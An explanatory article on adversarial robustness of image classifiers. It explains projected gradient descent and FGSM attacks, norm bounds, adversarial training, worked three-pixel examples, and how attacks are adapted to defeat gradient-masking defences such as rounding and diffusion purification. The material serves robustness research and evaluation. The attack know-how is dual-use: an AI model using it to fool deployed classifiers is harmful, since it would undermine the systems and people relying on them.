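# Projected gradient descent attacks and how they are adapted to new defences

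## Measuring robustness by attacking a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs that an image classifier labels correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, though a person may see no difference. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes, usually measured by attacking the model and counting its failures. Most strong tests are based on projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in a direction that raises the model's error and pulls the result back inside an allowed region.

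Random testing is a poor substitute for attacking a model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

### Logits, loss and the gradient of the input

A trained classifier is a fixed function. Its input x is an image written out as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, so x has 3,072 entries. The network turns these into one score per class. The scores are the logits, $z_1$ to $z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The true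 class's logit minus the highest other logit is the margin, which is negative when the model errs. A last operation, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and can pass for probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss L measures how badly this output fits the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, which is near zero when the model gives the true class almost all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and −1 and the first is the true class, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, the margin is 1 and the loss is about 0.35.

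Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Computing it takes little compute because backpropagation, the routine used to train the network, also yields this gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used it to build a fast one-step attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

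They also proposed an explanation for why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. If every value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of values, even though each value changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its effects on the score tend to cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their one-step attack raised the error of one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 89.4%.

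### What the attacker may know and do

A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker that an evaluator fixes in advance, and it determines whether an altered image counts as an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

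A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and its defence. A black-box attacker knows less. Depending on the threat model, it may see the class probabilities for each query or only the winning label, and the number of queries may be limited. Evaluators mostly assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands the black-box ones, but the converse does not hold.

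Capabilities come down to how far the attacker may move the input. Write the perturbation as δ, so that the altered image is x + δ. The threat model then names a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of δ, and a norm bound ε that this size may not exceed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

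with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ as the two extreme cases. The norms measure quite different things, as one perturbation shows. Let it change every one of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by exactly 8/255. The table sets its size in each norm beside the bounds that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, take as the reference points for that dataset.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this perturbation | Reference bound |
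|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 1,024 (all of them) | none |
| ℓ1 | sum of all the changes, ignoring sign | 96.4 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one value | 8/255, about 0.031 | 8/255 |

So a perturbation just inside the ℓ∞ bound lies far outside the usual ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds, and a robustness claim has no definite meaning unless it includes the norm.

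The bound is written as a fraction of 255 because computers store each colour channel of a pixel as an 8-bit number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step is 1/255, so ε = 8/255 lets every channel of every pixel change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8. The choice of 8/255 is a convention. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked for published reasons for the standard bounds and knew of none. There are, however, limits on how large a useful bound can be. According to Carlini and colleagues, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and one of 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

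A small norm is a rough stand-in for the condition that a person would still give the input the same label. Real attackers can rotate a picture or stick tape on a road sign, and no norm bound describes those changes well. Carlini and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, resisting small norm-bounded changes does not show that a model will hold up under those conditions.

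### Adversarial training

Many of the models that researchers attack have gone through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right label to the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

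Here 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations and θ is the weights. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the resulting examples. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version on MNIST, the error on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from the worst-case choice of perturbation. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner step. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

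### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Its true value depends on every perturbation within the bound, because an input counts as robust only if none of them changes the model's answer. No one can try them all, so an attack tries a few dozen or a few thousand along a path set by its loss, step size and starting point.

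A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, because it produces an image that anyone can measure against the bound and feed to the model. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the bound, or the search may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts every failure as a robust input, so it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows how stronger attacks lower the upper limit on a model's measured robustness. In white-box tests with the same weights and the same bound of 8/255, the network kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step method, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points, and a better attack could reduce its accuracy below 45.8%. The gap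 can be much wider, as with defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5% before Carlini and Wagner reached 100% against it.

Unlike an attack, a certified bound sets a lower limit on robustness by proving that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label of a given input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calculates this size by dividing the gap between class scores by a limit on how fast that gap can change. Such proofs hold only for the inputs they cover. Carlini and colleagues add that most of them require specially designed networks, and that they often guarantee far less robustness than the best uncertified defences appear to have when attacked.

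### One bound, or the smallest perturbation

An evaluator can ask how many inputs survive at a stated bound. That calls for a fixed-budget attack, which holds ε constant and looks for the worst loss within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Or the evaluator can ask, for each input separately, how small a perturbation is enough to cause an error. A minimum-norm attack addresses this by making the size of δ the thing to minimise and the error a condition:

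$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)\neq y$$

In both cases x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The distance reported by a minimum-norm attack is likewise an upper limit on the true minimum, because the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found and a smaller one may exist. Errors in either case make the model look more robust than it is.

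The distances contain more information. An input survives at bound ε exactly when its minimum distance is greater than ε, so a list of distances settles the fixed-budget question for every bound at once. Suppose five test images have minimum distances of 1, 3, 3, 6 and 12 in units of 1/255. At a bound of 2/255 four of them survive and robust accuracy is 80%. At 4/255 it is 40%, at 8/255 it is 20%, and from 12/255 onwards it is zero. In general, with $d_i$ for the distance of input i and N for the number of inputs,

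$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The graph of ρ is the robustness–perturbation curve. It begins at the model's ordinary accuracy, since an image that the model gets wrong without any help has distance zero, and it can only fall from there. Carlini and colleagues point out how cheap the whole curve becomes with a minimum-norm attack: run it once, sort the distances, and sweep a threshold along them. A fixed-budget attack, used naively, needs a fresh run for each point, although a binary search over ε for each input cuts the cost.

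Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing single-bound figures with robustness curves, because accuracy at a few chosen bounds may not show a model's full behaviour. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adopted the curves for the same reason. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 still gave results for only one bound.

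The choice of bound matters because a model can be more robust than another at one bound and less robust at a different one. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which one classifier keeps every point safe at a bound of ε but loses all of them at 2ε, while another keeps half its points at both. The first is therefore more robust at ε and the second at 2ε. They found the same pattern in real networks on CIFAR-10, with PGD as the attack. The table gives the robust accuracy of three small networks of the same design. One was trained by a method they label KW, which replaces the ordinary loss with a "robust loss".

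| ℓ∞ bound | Standard training | Adversarial training | KW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% |

Adversarial training leads by five points at the smallest bound but trails by nineteen at the largest. The curves were measured with PGD, so part of the gap could come from the attack working less well on one network than on the other. The networks also have only two convolutional layers each, so the results may not hold for larger models.

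Scionis and colleagues examined 30 published defences, including several large, recent ones. For ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, at the reference bound of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 70.3% robust accuracy and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together had 58.9%. At larger bounds the order reverses. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they found just one pair of models whose order reversed only beyond the reference bound, so such reversals seem uncommon in the norm that most leaderboards use. But all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ rankings across the range of bounds tested. Some of these shifts probably reflect small differences in robust accuracy, because a difference of a percentage point or less can move a model several places where the models' accuracies are close.

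When two models' curves are compared, both are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower either one. To save computing time, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model as soon as an attack that takes little computation puts its curve below that of an established model, since further attacks can only lower the new model's curve. The reliability of this shortcut depends on how strongly the established model was attacked, because a stronger attack might bring its curve below the new model's.

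## How the projected gradient descent attack works

A fixed-budget attack searches the images within the norm bound for one with a high loss. No formula gives the maximum loss for a deep network, but the attacker can compute the gradient at any point to find a direction that increases the loss. PGD developed from an earlier method that used the gradient only once.

### From one gradient step to many

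Close to the original image, a linear approximation describes the loss fairly well:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

If no value may change by more than ε, each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as the gradient entry beside it. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

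$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

For logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, FGSM finds exactly the worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ bound. On one such model, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation, and the approximation tends to get worse as the step gets longer. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

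Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed this weakness in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They attacked Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time. With a bound of 2/255, the single step cut its accuracy by about half. Accuracy stayed at about the same level when they widened the bound sixteenfold, to 32/255. It approached zero only at 128/255, when people could no longer recognise the images either.

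Their remedy was to take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one, so that the path can bend as the loss does. This is the basic iterative method:

$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The clip pulls every value back to within ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0–255 scale with a step size α of 1, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, slightly more than the attack needs to reach the edge of the allowed region. The iterative attack did more damage than the single-step attack at every ε below 48.

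Using many steps instead of one matters even more when a developer has trained the model against the one-step attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on one-step examples that pushed each image towards the class the model considered least likely. At a bound of 8/255, this training raised accuracy against the one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. Against the iterative version, the network's accuracy was only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with ordinary training.

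Mądry and colleagues found a more extreme case on CIFAR-10. After training on FGSM examples, their wide network correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images and 95.1% of FGSM examples, but no images after seven steps of PGD. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones in their ImageNet experiments, and called the effect label leaking. Because FGSM uses the true label to make a simple and predictable change, a model can learn to infer the label from that change. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack.

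Mądry and colleagues kept the iterative update almost unchanged. They added a random starting point and repeated runs from different starts, and they described the attack as a standard optimisation method applied to the inner maximisation of adversarial training. They also showed that training against the iterative attack works. Kurakin and colleagues had tried this on ImageNet without benefit, and suspected that it might need much larger models.

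### The direction of each step

PGD carries out the inner maximisation by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, g^{t}\big)$$

Here $g^t$ is the direction of the step, α is its size, and Proj returns the allowed image nearest to the point that the step reached. The usual choice for $g^t$ is the direction of steepest ascent, which is the step of size 1 that raises the linear approximation of the loss the most:

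$$g = \arg\max_{\|v\|_p \le 1}\; v\cdot\nabla_x L$$

The answer depends on the norm that measures the step. Under ℓ∞, every entry of v may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the other entries do, so the term-by-term argument behind FGSM applies again:

$$g_\infty = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Under ℓ2, the entries share one budget of length. The product $v\cdot\nabla_x L$ equals the length of v times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when v points along the gradient and uses its full length:

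$$g_2 = \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

Under ℓ1, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient entry. This is slow on an image with thousands of values, so practical ℓ1 attacks change several of the most sensitive values at each step. Evaluators normally measure the step in the same norm as the bound.

Neither the ℓ∞ nor the ℓ2 direction depends on the gradient's length. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) explains that this is useful because raw gradients at the original images are typically too small for efficient progress. With cross-entropy loss, for example, the derivative with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$, which is only −0.0001 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9999. A raw gradient step would hardly move the image, whereas a sign step moves each value by the full α unless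 its gradient entry is exactly zero.

The sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so it changes a pixel that barely affects the loss as much as one that affects it strongly. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) object to this loss of information and propose a version that uses the raw gradient. In their experiments, it outperformed PGD in various settings without extra computation.

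The attack raises the loss, so "descent" is accurate only in the sense of lowering the negative of the loss. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, calls the usual name incorrect and notes that practitioners prefer repeated sign steps to plain gradient steps. In papers on ℓ∞ attacks, "PGD" nearly always means the version with sign steps.

### Projection and valid pixel values

For an ℓ∞ bound, the nearest allowed perturbation is easy to find: cut every entry of δ that exceeds ε back to ε, and every entry below −ε back to −ε. For an ℓ2 bound, the attacker leaves δ alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise shrinks the whole vector to length ε without changing its direction:

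$$\mathrm{Proj}_\infty(\delta)_i = \min\{\varepsilon,\max\{-\varepsilon,\delta_i\}\}, \qquad \mathrm{Proj}_2(\delta) = \frac{\varepsilon\,\delta}{\max\{\varepsilon,\|\delta\|_2\}}$$

The result must also be a valid image. Under ℓ∞, one clip can enforce both conditions. If u is the point that the step reached, the new value of pixel i on the 0–1 scale is

$$x_i^{t+1} = \min\big\{1,\; x_i+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\varepsilon,\; u_i\}\big\}$$

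With ε = 0.10, a pixel value of 0.97 may fall to 0.87 but can rise only to 1, the top of the valid range. Software does not always enforce this range by default. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, describes clipping to the valid range as a user-configurable option for FGSM. An evaluator should check the range of the returned images before counting any of them as successes.

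With the other norms, the order of projecting and clipping matters. Many attacks project onto the norm ball first and then clip to valid pixel values. The resulting image is always allowed, but it may not be the nearest allowed image. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) proved that under ℓ1 this shortcut can prevent the attack from reaching part of the allowed region.

A two-pixel example shows the problem with projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping. Let the original image be (0.9, 0.5) and the ℓ1 bound 0.4, and suppose a step reaches (1.3, 0.7). The nearest point in the ℓ1 ball is (1.2, 0.6), which clipping to [0, 1] changes to (1.0, 0.6), a total perturbation of 0.2. The nearest point that satisfies both the ℓ1 bound and the pixel range is (1.0, 0.7), a total perturbation of 0.3. The first method halves the second pixel's change to meet the ℓ1 bound, which is unnecessary because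 clipping also reduces the first pixel's change. In Croce and Hein's tests on two CIFAR-10 models, the exact projection improved almost every ℓ1 attack they tried. They expect the largest effect under ℓ1 because the usual ℓ1 bound of 12 is much larger than the usual bounds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

PGD is practical only when the projection is quick to compute. This may partly explain why, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) observe, the common tools for testing robustness rely mainly on projected gradients and mostly handle the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

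### A worked example with three pixels

Take an image with three pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and a classifier whose margin is

$$m(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 1$$

At the original image x, the margin is 1.00 − 0.20 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.25, so the classifier is right. The attacker starts at x, with an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.10 and a step size of α = 0.04, and uses the negative margin as the loss. The gradient of that loss is (−2, 1, −0.5) everywhere, and its sign is (−1, +1, −1). Each step therefore lowers the first and third values by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04.

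| Step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.86) | (0.46, 0.24, 0.86) | 0.11 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28, 0.82) | (0.42, 0.28, 0.82) | −0.03 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.32, 0.78) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.80) | −0.10 |

The first two steps stay inside the bound, and each lowers the margin by 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.14. After the second step, the classifier is wrong, so the attack has succeeded. The third step would bring the total change in each value to 0.12, so the projection cuts it back to 0.10, which leaves the margin at −0.10. Further steps also exceed the bound, and the projection returns them to the same point.

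That point is the worst within the bound, because the margin can fall by at most 0.10 × 3.5 = 0.35. A single FGSM step of size 0.10 would also have reached it, because this classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, and the smaller steps let the attacker follow it.

The same attacker could instead have an ℓ2 bound of 0.10. The gradient has length √5.25, about 2.29, so each normalised step of 0.04 lowers the margin by about 0.092. The first two steps reduce the margin from 0.25 to 0.158 and then to 0.067. The third reduces it to −0.025, but the point is now 0.12 from the original. Projection brings the point back to distance 0.10, where the margin is 0.021 and the classifier is right again. An evaluator who checked the prediction before projecting would record a success that the threat model rules out. No ℓ2 perturbation within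 the bound can succeed, because the margin can fall by at most 0.229.

### What the evaluator has to choose

The attacker can choose several parts of the update, including the loss. By default, the attack raises the cross-entropy on the true label. A targeted attack instead lowers the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class, so the step has the opposite sign. Later attacks often use losses computed directly from the logits.

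The step size multiplied by the number of steps limits how far the attack can move the image. The table compares some published settings, and its last column gives this product as a multiple of ε.

| Source and dataset | Bound | Step size | Steps | Greatest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
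| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, CIFAR-10, test | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.05 | 500 | 50ε |

An attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the region only if its steps add up to at least ε. From a random start, it may need to move up to 2ε to reach the opposite side, which is farther than the seven-step setting allows. Mądry and colleagues preferred sign steps partly because each value moves by exactly α, whatever the gradient's scale, which makes the step size easier to choose. More steps require more computation, since each one needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. A fixed step size can leave the attack jumping back and forth around a maximum, a problem that adaptive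 schedules address.

The basic iterative method starts at the original image, while Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the bound. A random start moves the attack away from the original image, where gradients may be tiny. It also makes repeated runs useful, because an otherwise deterministic attack would produce the same result each time from the same start. On their MNIST network, accuracy was 91.8% after one run of 100 steps and 89.3% after 20 such runs from different random starts, where an image counted as robust only if the network classified it correctly in every run.

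Finally, the evaluator decides which point to keep. The simplest code returns the last one, although a step can overshoot and lower the loss. Croce and Hein keep the point with the highest loss so far, which takes almost no extra computation because the attack already computes the loss. When measuring robust accuracy, this can still miss a successful attack, because the model may be wrong at a point with lower loss. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.30 at one point and no other class more than 0.25. The cross-entropy is 1.20 and the model is right. At another point, the true class has 0.45 and a wrong class has 0.50, so the loss is only 0.80 but the model is wrong. It is safer to check the prediction at every projected point and keep any that the model gets wrong.

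### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

PGD is a local search. It increases the loss from its starting point and can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than everywhere nearby but possibly lower than elsewhere in the region. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from many starting points and comparing the losses it reached.

One set of experiments plotted the loss during 20 PGD runs around the same image. The loss rose in a similar way in each run and levelled off after a small number of steps. A larger test used five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. It started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image and let every run continue until its loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, without outliers. The losses were much lower on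 the adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at different maxima. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points in the region would be, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The region therefore contained many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, and it seemed to matter little which one an attack found.

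This led Mądry and colleagues to claim that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. First-order attacks rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They conjectured that no such attack would find significantly better maxima than PGD does, and that a network robust against PGD would therefore resist all of them. As further support, they ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which was weaker than PGD with cross-entropy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy against it, compared with 45.8% against the cross-entropy version. These accuracies date from 2017 and are now of historical interest.

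The claim was a conjecture based on experiments with particular models, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. Failing to find such maxima from many random starts suggests that few starting points lead to them, but doesn't rule them out. If one start in 100,000 leads to a higher maximum, 100,000 random starts still have about a 37% chance of missing it. An attack that chooses its starting points or steps more cleverly might find it sooner. The large test also covered only ten images.

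Runs can reach similar final losses without coming near the highest loss. Under gradient masking, a defence makes the gradients absent, misleading or noisy, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Every run may then stall at a similarly low loss, so the histogram of final losses would be as narrow as if they had all come near the highest loss.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* contains a result that fits this worry. It concerns an MNIST network that had the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' and was adversarially trained against ℓ∞ PGD. Under an ℓ2 bound of 2.0, the network's accuracy was 68.8% against PGD with ten restarts, but 18.2% against the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The gap shows how far PGD can overstate robustness. Mądry and colleagues had used PGD to conclude that their MNIST network kept quite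 good accuracy at ℓ2 bounds as large as 4.5. The result does not refute the conjecture as worded, because the Boundary Attack is not a first-order method and the landscape experiments used a different norm.

Their inspection of that network's weights suggests a reason. Its first layer had turned into threshold filters, which output zero for every pixel value below some level. A small change to a pixel below the threshold does not change the output, so the gradient there is zero. An ℓ2 attacker may change a few pixels by enough to cross the threshold, but the gradient does not show that this would help. Not every model trained this way has the problem. On an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, ℓ2 PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 59.0% accuracy compared with 65.5% for the Boundary Attack.

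A poor choice of loss can weaken PGD even when the gradients are sound. Kurakin and colleagues tested two iterative attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network, using the same bound of 16/255, step size and number of steps. Accuracy fell to 25.9% when the attack raised the loss on the true class, and to 0.7% when it lowered the loss on the least likely class. Mądry and colleagues' landscape experiments measured cross-entropy on the true label, so the agreement they found between runs is little evidence of what the same steps would achieve with another loss.

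## Why the attack must be adapted to each defence

PGD can overstate robustness even on an ordinary network, and the error can be much larger when a defence masks the gradients. An evaluator therefore has to study the defence and change the attack to suit it.

### What makes an attack adaptive

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows how it makes them but not which ones it will make during the test.

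If the developer changes the defence after the test, the attacker has to adapt the attack to the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to test data in ordinary machine learning. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it scores well on the test data can't use that score to predict how it will do on new data. Likewise, a developer who keeps adjusting a defence until it survives a certain attack learns little about how it would do against other attacks.

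An attack adapted to one defence may not be adapted to the next. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one.

A defence can score well against a fixed attack without being robust, because measured robust accuracy also counts inputs that have adversarial examples the attack failed to find. A developer who tests many designs against the same attack and keeps the highest-scoring one may be choosing the design that makes the attack miss adversarial examples most often.

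The three-pixel classifier from the worked example illustrates this. Its margin is $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 1$, the image is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) and the ℓ∞ bound is 0.10. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Rounding does not alter this image, so the margin is still 0.25. However, a tiny change to a pixel does not change its rounded value, so the gradient is exactly zero. PGD therefore never moves from the original image, and the evaluator records the input as robust.

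An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. Two steps of 0.04 then lead to (0.42, 0.28, 0.82). The defence rounds this to (0.4, 0.3, 0.8), where the margin is −0.10 and the classifier is wrong. The attack also needed two steps against the undefended classifier, so the rounding did not delay it.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured how much accuracy drops when the attacker knows about the defence, using images of web-shop pages that AI agents process. Two defences that take little compute, JPEG compression and added noise, kept 40.0% and 39.6% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about them, but only 8.3% and 12.1% against one who did. The test covered only 60 pages, but the gaps are larger than the uncertainty around the figures. Part of the drop may come from extra attempts, because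 the figures for the attacker who knew about the defences count the worst result of several attacks, including the original one.

A weak attack also undermines adversarial training, as it did for the networks trained on FGSM examples. Researchers often combine a new defence with adversarial training, expecting the two together to be stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. One combined model that Athalye and colleagues tested kept 80% accuracy against its developers' attack but only 30% against an adapted one, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

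### The replaceable parts of PGD

PGD is easy to adapt because its main parts are separate. A general form of the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha^{t}\, u(\hat g^{t})\big), \qquad \hat g^{t} \approx \nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)$$

Here $\hat g^t$ is an estimate of the loss gradient and 𝒮 is the allowed set. The update rule consists of u, which turns the gradient estimate into a direction, and the step size $\alpha^t$, which may now change from step to step.

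| Part | Basic ℓ∞ attack | Reason to replace it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy on the true label | it hardly changes, or it ignores part of the defence | a loss on the logits, or one that also covers a detector |
| Gradient estimate | backpropagation through the whole model | some operation has no useful derivative, or the output is random | the derivative of a similar smooth function, or an average over random draws |
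| Allowed set | ℓ∞ ball and valid pixel range | the threat model sets a different limit | another norm's ball, with its own projection |
| Update rule | sign step of fixed size | the search stalls or jumps around a maximum | momentum, or steps that shrink over time |

The update rule needs only a direction, however the attacker obtained it, and the projection needs only a point. An attacker can therefore change the loss without rewriting the rest. In the rounding example, the attacker changed only the gradient estimate. Changing one part at a time also makes it easier to see which change helped.

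The gradient estimate can be quite rough, because the attacker uses it only to choose the next point, and the evaluator checks the finished image on the real defence. A poor estimate can make the attack miss adversarial examples, but it cannot create false ones. It may also slow the attack down. Athalye and colleagues often needed more iterations with approximate gradients, because each step was inexact. For defences with random outputs, one wrong answer could be due to chance, so in some of their tests they counted a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

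The most effective adaptations are often simple. Tramèr and colleagues kept each attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient steps on a suitable loss, and added complexity only when that failed. Their final attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the papers that proposed the defences. Simple attacks are also easier to fix, because there are fewer possible causes of failure.

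Diffusion purification, a more recent defence, passes each image through a generative model that adds noise and then removes it, which should also remove the attacker's perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that such defences gave meaningful protection against ordinary PGD. However, a simple PGD-style attack that averaged its gradients over random draws did better than four attacks designed specifically for diffusion purification. Those tests measured how well perturbations made against one purifier worked against others, so the ranking might differ for an attacker with full access to the target.

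In most areas of computer security, people still find the best attacks themselves and use software mainly as an aid. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that image classifiers are an exception, because algorithms that need little computation, such as PGD, break their defences far more effectively than any person could. People mainly choose the parts of the algorithm.

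### Attacks that assume more and attacks that need no gradient

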